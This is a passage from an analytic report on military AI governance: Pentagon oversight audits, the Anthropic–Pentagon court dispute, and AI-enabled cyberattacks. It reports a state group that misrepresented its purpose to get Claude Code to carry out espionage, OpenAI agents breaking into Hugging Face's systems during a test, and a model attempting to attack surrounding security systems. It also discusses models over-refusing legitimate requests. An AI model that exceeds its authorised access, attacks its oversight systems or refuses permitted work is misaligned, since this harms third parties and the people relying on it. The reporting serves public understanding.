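| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment | 3 |

A careful team should find some risks, so it is not necessarily a bad sign that six teams did. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because software that worked in tests can fail when the enemy changes tactics. But some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. The survey covered only ten selected projects and relied on officials' own accounts, so it cannot show how common these problems are among the other uses.

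The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. An official who ignores them therefore may not be disobeying an order, even though the department promised to follow them.

The Responsible AI Division, which promotes the tenets, is also very small. It had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts reported difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

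The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but the audit had appeared only eight days earlier. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that two earlier GAO recommendations on managing AI remain open, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through. The GAO cannot order the Pentagon to act, so it asked Congress to consider doing so.

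In a January speech, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes the idea that safety and speed are opposed. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations, because testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. Daniels is right about reliability testing, but some safeguards, such as a second look at each target, take time, and the Pentagon has to choose between those safeguards and speed.

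### What other armed forces publish

Britain has the closest equivalent to the American rules. In 2022, its defence ministry adopted five ethical principles and rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government refused, which makes it harder to tell which weapons the 2022 policy rules out.

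NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They include lawfulness, accountability, reliability, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are a common minimum for allies with very different armies. NATO set up a board to help members apply them, but each government remains in charge of its own forces.

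China's best-known public statements on military AI are diplomatic papers. In one from December 2021, it urged governments to keep weapon systems under human control and not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI. China writes such papers to influence other governments, so they are weak evidence of the orders its own officers receive, which may be stricter or looser.

Russia, which is at war, has also explained its position in papers for the Geneva talks. It accepts that human control over autonomous weapons is important, but it wants each state to choose the form of control and argues that direct control need not be the only option. It says a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change what the weapon does or switch it off, which would allow one machine to supervise another.

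Israel's army gave a more specific account in June 2024, after criticism of its targeting in Gaza. It said that its software helps analysts find information about possible targets, and that an analyst must independently check each target before an attack. Intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine *+972* said the checks were much more cursory, which the army denied. The army has not published its full orders, so outsiders cannot compare them with the statement.

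The table compares who can check compliance with each policy and what may follow a breach.

| | Who can check | What may follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon officials and its inspector general; the GAO and Congress | Officials can refuse approval or discipline staff; Congress can cut funds |
| United Kingdom | The defence ministry; Parliament and its auditors | Mostly internal correction or discipline; political pressure from Parliament |
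| NATO | Each member government, with advice from NATO's board | NATO cannot fine or expel a member |
| China | The armed forces and the Communist Party leadership that commands them | The 2021 paper sets no penalty |
| Russia | The armed forces and the government | The diplomatic papers set no penalty |
| Israel | Military lawyers; the attorney general and the Supreme Court | Discipline or a criminal investigation |

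In all six cases, a soldier who commits a war crime can face prosecution regardless of what the AI policy allows. The consequences are much less clear for an official who skips a test or approves unreliable software that has not yet killed anyone. Directive 3000.09 specifies no penalty for either. An American court-martial can punish disobedience of a lawful order, but most of the directive addresses officials who design, buy and approve weapons, many of whom are civilians.

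The American and British systems have an advantage over the Chinese and Russian ones because people outside the chain of command can demand answers and publish what they learn. The GAO found the empty posts and the inactive council this way. But auditors usually review decisions after they are made and depend on the armed forces for much of their information.

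## Can AI companies limit military use of their models?

Where laws and military directives allow a use of AI, a supplier's terms may be the only rule against it. An AI company can refuse to sell to an army, or sell on conditions that the army accepts. The main test of such conditions is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which insisted on two limits on the use of its model Claude. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

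### Usage policies, contracts and refusals

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A company can usually change its standard policy at will, but a negotiated contract can set different terms for one customer and bind both sides to them. Policies and contracts both rely on the customer to comply. If a customer violates one, the company can end the service or sue, but only once it learns of the violation.

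Companies also train models to refuse some requests and may add filters that block others. A refusal takes effect immediately, but a model may refuse a legitimate request that resembles a dangerous one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

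The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a separate version of Anthropic's Claude. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down after delivery, so it would probably never have known if an analyst had used Claude Gov for forbidden surveillance.

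### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon accepted both limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing the use of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

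Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could buy location data lawfully and then have a model build a profile of everyone in a city, which would take human analysts far too long.

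The demand applied to other AI companies as well as Anthropic. In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

An Anthropic executive made the Pentagon more suspicious that winter by questioning the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's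 reliability, the law or something else.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Lin points out in the order that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

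### The designations

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have stopped a shipyard with a military contract from using Claude to answer emails about civilian ferries. The government later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order.

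Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two procurement laws: section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it difficult to reconcile that email with Michael's memorandum from two days earlier, in which he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

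### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two public orders in a San Francisco court. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked all three while the case continued. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government can make an American company a potential saboteur. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

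On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, "or otherwise subvert" it. She concluded that this definition covers covert acts and hacks, but not a contract term that a company openly insists on.

The evidence about Claude also favoured Anthropic. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it remotely. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. The Pentagon's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Lin attributed to the company's public criticism. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's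 right to free speech and its right to notice and a chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

These findings address the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle well, because the government offered no evidence that it could. They do less to address the fear that Claude might refuse an order because of its training. Testers can try only some of the requests that soldiers will make, so Claude could still refuse one unexpectedly, as could other companies' models.

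### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation separately in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, a three-judge panel declined to suspend it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed financial harm to one company against court management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war and found the balance favoured the government.

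On 25 September, the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. FASCSA has a similar list of acts, but it applies to "any person", adds "extract data", and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic does so by training Claude not to do certain tasks.

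Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He worried about a failure in combat and warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

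Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. By the same reasoning, a rule against "forging, stealing or otherwise altering tickets" would not apply to a clerk who corrects a misspelt name. The majority can reply that "extract data", which is also on the list, need not involve malice.

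The word can have either meaning, but the majority's reading is very broad. National Law Review warns that it could cover an online software company just because the company can cut off customers who do not pay. It could also cover any AI company that trains its models to refuse requests, as all the leading American developers do. The defense secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. That is a weak safeguard if courts defer to him as readily as this panel's majority did when it accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude.

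### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
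| Chance to respond | Required before the penalties | Enough to have it afterwards |

The wording of the two laws explains the disagreement over motive. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 has a narrower definition. Both judges could therefore believe Anthropic acted in good faith and still reach opposite results.

The difference between the two laws does not explain the disagreement over free speech, because the same Constitution applied in both cases. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the part of Katsas's opinion where he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years and first mentioned a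 supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

The timing cannot show whether the designation was a response to Anthropic's public statements or to its refusal of a contract term, because its final refusal was also a public statement. Michael's memorandum supports Lin, since he wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, since he demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop speaking publicly. Henderson thought the designation was unlawful either way, so she did not decide the question.

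Lin was also reviewing harsher measures. A ban on all business with military contractors looks more like a punishment than a decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems does. Lin blocked the wider bans. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but it does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

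### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case before the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words point to different threats.

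Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The Trump administration opposed it on 18 November. It told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

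The request still appears to be pending as of early December, and the exclusion remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, however, and the full court rarely grants such requests.

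### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. It published part of the contract, which permits use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the published clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause adds little to existing Pentagon rules. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

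OpenAI also said that it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. This could limit use more effectively than Anthropic's contract did, because a filter can block a request that a contract only forbids. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business. If OpenAI's filters work as described, they are closer to the risk that worried Katsas than Claude Gov's usage policy is.

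In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In April 2026, it reportedly agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. Under the reported contract, the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful military decisions. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February 2026. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' terms differ in practice.

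### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected governments, not company executives, should decide how a country uses force. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company's response. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

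Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company need not sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A helicopter manufacturer, for example, knows better than its customers how much weight the rotor can lift. But an army can exceed the stated load in an emergency, while Anthropic's contract prohibited autonomous warfare even if a commander accepted the risk. The Pentagon was free to reject that condition and buy from another company.

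Reliability is a better argument for Anthropic's limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The Pentagon can test whether Claude confuses soldiers with civilians, and Anthropic could lift the weapons limit if a later model passed. The surveillance limit rests mostly on a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, which legislators normally decide.

However, Congress has not defined how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs, so allowing "all lawful uses" leaves that decision to Pentagon officials rather than legislators. The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress set the limits. Until it does, a supplier's terms are an unreliable substitute because companies can drop them under pressure. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

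### Replacing the model

A third view is that the government should be able to replace any model, so that no supplier's terms can delay an operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said the Pentagon had many to choose from.

Moving away from Claude was harder in practice. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the model. In late March, weeks after the designation, the military was still using it in the bombing campaign against Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Week. The Post described Claude as "deeply embedded" in military systems.

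The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, partly addresses this problem by barring suppliers from disabling or changing AI systems without government approval. Anthropic already could not do that to models on Pentagon systems, so the rule would matter more for models that a company runs in its own cloud. It does not cover refusals that were already part of a model when the government approved it, and preventing a shutdown does not ensure that a substitute is ready.

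To have a replacement model ready, the Pentagon could test two models on each important task and keep its data in a form that both can use. This would cost more, and staff would still have to adjust after a switch, because two models with the same error rate can make different mistakes. For example, if each misreads 2 per cent of intercepted messages, but one struggles with slang and the other with place names, analysts who had learned to double-check slang would have to learn to double-check place names.

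Being able to replace AI suppliers easily would protect the government from them, but it would also weaken any limit that only one supplier insists on. If Anthropic keeps Claude out of autonomous weapons, it still cannot stop the Pentagon from using another company's model in them. Suppliers' limits would amount to a ban only if every capable supplier kept them, and those companies would then have the kind of veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking.

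## How does AI change cyberattacks, and which rules apply?

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster, lets one attacker attack more targets, and reduces the skill an attacker needs. By December 2026, the best models could take over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Nobody has shown publicly that they can do the same to a real network with a competent security team watching it.

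The rules depend on who is attacking. Civilian law and AI companies' safety policies govern models that attackers might use. A state's cyber operations fall under general international law, voluntary UN norms and, in war, international humanitarian law.

### Cost, speed, scale and skill

Breaking into a network takes skilled labour, including studying the target, finding a weakness, working out how to exploit it, and trying something else when that fails. An AI agent can now do much of this work, so an attacker can pay for computing time instead of salaries. The agent can also run around the clock, and an attacker can often afford to run dozens of copies at once.

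AI helps attackers differently depending on the skills they have. A military hacking unit already has experts, so AI mostly lets it attack more targets, such as every supplier of an enemy's air force instead of the five largest. AI gives a small criminal gang skills it lacked, but the gang still has to turn a break-in into money without getting caught.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used software that lets an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt its next attempt. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack.

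The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Its head, Richard Horne, expects both criminals and states, including China and Russia, to use AI to find flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

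The best-known case of a state using AI this way is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The group got Claude to help by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

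Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. The campaign shows that a model can do most of the work in a real operation, but the 80 to 90 per cent figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

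### The AI Security Institute's tests

The most useful public measurements of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with weak defences. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

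In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control technology, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network rather than in the industrial part. A newer version finished Cooling Tower a few weeks later.

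AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models found routes through it anyway. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

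| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

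Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons, since chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in 12 runs in a row.

The typical cost was also low. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, attempts on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000. A real attacker would have other expenses, but the cost of computing would not be the main obstacle.

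AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

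Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much because it had few long tasks and the new models completed nearly all of them. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Most of the human times are also experts' estimates rather than measurements. Leaving out any single model moves the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5 months, so the estimate does not depend on one unusual result.

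### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to investigate alarms or disconnect suspicious machines. A real attacker who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes, but AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise models for setting them off. The result therefore shows that the models can get through technical barriers, but not that they can do so unnoticed.

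The models also had some help, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login details. According to Help Net Security, the network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, and AISI had to turn off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons.

Other differences may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British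 company networks on their own. He also warns that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The military system most like Zero Energy is probably a defence contractor's research network. A weapon's control system may run unusual software on a closed network, so the AISI result gives little direct evidence about it. But an attacker may not need access to the weapon if they can steal its design from the contractor.

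Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tests models on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15 to 30 per cent. This is rapid progress, but a model that succeeds on 30 per cent of medium challenges is still far from being able to break into any system.

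### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra's ability before it released the model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it meets either of these conditions without human help beyond an initial goal:

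- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, the company built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Outsiders cannot easily check such a judgment before release, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose a lower level and did not.

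The designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI decided that it had them and released Astra, giving the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring because about one in 12 attempts still got past Astra itself.

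AI agents can also carry out attacks that no malicious customer requested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since tested whether models attack surrounding security systems when their assigned task is very hard or impossible. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that behaves well in one company's tests may behave differently elsewhere.

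Company thresholds are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, bases its threshold on how much extra help a model gives attackers and how much harm could follow. A model could reach one company's threshold but not another's. Each company writes its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and can change the policy later.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they have some advantages. They can examine their own source code and settings without hiding, and a software company can remove a flaw before releasing the product. In a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI used several models to find and fix real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

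But defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. Suppose an attacker and a hospital both use AI to find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs two days to exploit it, but the hospital needs 30 days to test and install the repair without disrupting patient care. The hospital is exposed for 28 days even though both sides have equally good AI. If AI then cuts the attacker's work to two hours, the hospital is exposed for longer unless it can also install repairs faster. The NCSC now recommends installing repairs within hours, which many organisations cannot manage.

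Fixing software flaws is particularly hard for militaries because they keep equipment for decades. A navy may have to recertify a ship's control software before changing any code, and a vehicle's original supplier may no longer exist. AI can help secure new software before anyone attacks it, but old equipment often stays in service with flaws its owner knows about.

Safeguards can also slow defenders down. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found AI models often refused their requests, because a request to test one's own network can look like a request to attack someone else's. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Vetting helps a large bank more than a small water company that has no security staff to apply for it.

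Restricted access gives defenders a head start only until similar models are freely available. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, such models were six to ten months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and AISI later found a smaller gap. According to Help Net Security, Haigh estimates the gap at four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

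The claim that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do is believable for large software companies, because they can find a flaw and ship the repair themselves. It is weaker for hospitals, utilities and armies that depend on old systems, at least for the next few years. There is also little evidence from daily practice, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use.

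### Rules for companies and their customers

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties for companies whose models could help attackers. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers to consider. A company that sells such a model in the EU must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

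A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Signatories must assess cyber offence as one of four specified risks. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

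These duties apply to the company that sells the model, not to an army that builds a hacking agent on it. If an intelligence agency trains a model for its own use and never puts it on the market, the Act probably does not cover the model. Criminal law applies to ordinary hackers whether or not they use AI, but governments seldom prosecute hackers who work for them.

| Who acts | Main rules | Who can enforce them |
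|---|---|---|
| A company that sells a capable model in the EU | The AI Act and the company's own policy | The European Commission; the company |
| A criminal who uses the model | Criminal law | Police and courts, if they can find the criminal |
| A state, in peacetime | International law and UN norms | Mostly the injured state |
| A state, in armed conflict | International humanitarian law | Commanders and courts; the other party has few lawful means |

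### UN norms in peacetime

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should also not attack other countries' emergency response teams, and should encourage people to report software flaws.

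Under the most important norm for infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. The word "intentionally" matters more once AI agents act on their own. If a state sends an agent to copy files from a water company and the agent shuts down the pumps by mistake, the state can argue that it kept to the norm. A better norm would also cover damage that the state should have foreseen.

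These norms largely don't cover espionage. If Anthropic was right that China ran the 2025 campaign, China would have broken criminal laws in the victims' countries, but international law has no general ban on spying. States also disagree about how far respect for another country's sovereignty restricts cyber operations that cause no damage.

Binding law still applies alongside the voluntary norms. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and most states accept that a cyber operation with effects like those of a bomb could count as force. Very few operations have come close to that level. The norms matter most for operations below it, but that is also where states have the least to fear from breaking them. In July 2025, governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on these questions, but it works by consensus, like the talks on autonomous weapons.

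### The law of war in cyberspace

During an armed conflict, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to cyberattacks as they do to bombs. A hacking unit may disable an enemy air-defence network but not a civilian hospital's records. However, these duties can be difficult to apply to cyber operations because they mostly govern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary".

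A cyber operation that physically destroys a generator is clearly an attack, but governments disagree about whether one that only switches off the generator's controls also counts. France and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat disabling a system as an attack even without physical damage, while Israel has argued that physical damage is necessary. Governments also disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects. If it is not, an army could delete a city's civil records without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects, although other rules might still forbid it.

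The broader view fits the purpose of the law better, because families who lose their heating for two weeks in January suffer in much the same way whether a missile or a program stopped the power station.

AI makes the duty of precaution harder to fulfil. Military and civilian traffic often share cables and servers, so an AI agent has to identify what it has reached as well as find a way in. Proportionality also requires a commander to foresee the likely harm. Zero Energy's designers had reviewed its security but did not foresee the routes the models found. A commander who releases such an agent into an enemy network would likewise have trouble predicting which systems it will pass through, and should therefore restrict it to a fixed list of targets or have a person approve each new one.

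### The Pentagon's exemption for cyber tools

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons that use kinetic or non-kinetic force, so it applies to a drone that jams a radar. But it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". If an AI agent hacks the same radar and switches it off, the directive's rules on human judgment, testing and limits of time and area do not apply. The directive does require the weapons it covers to be protected against hackers.

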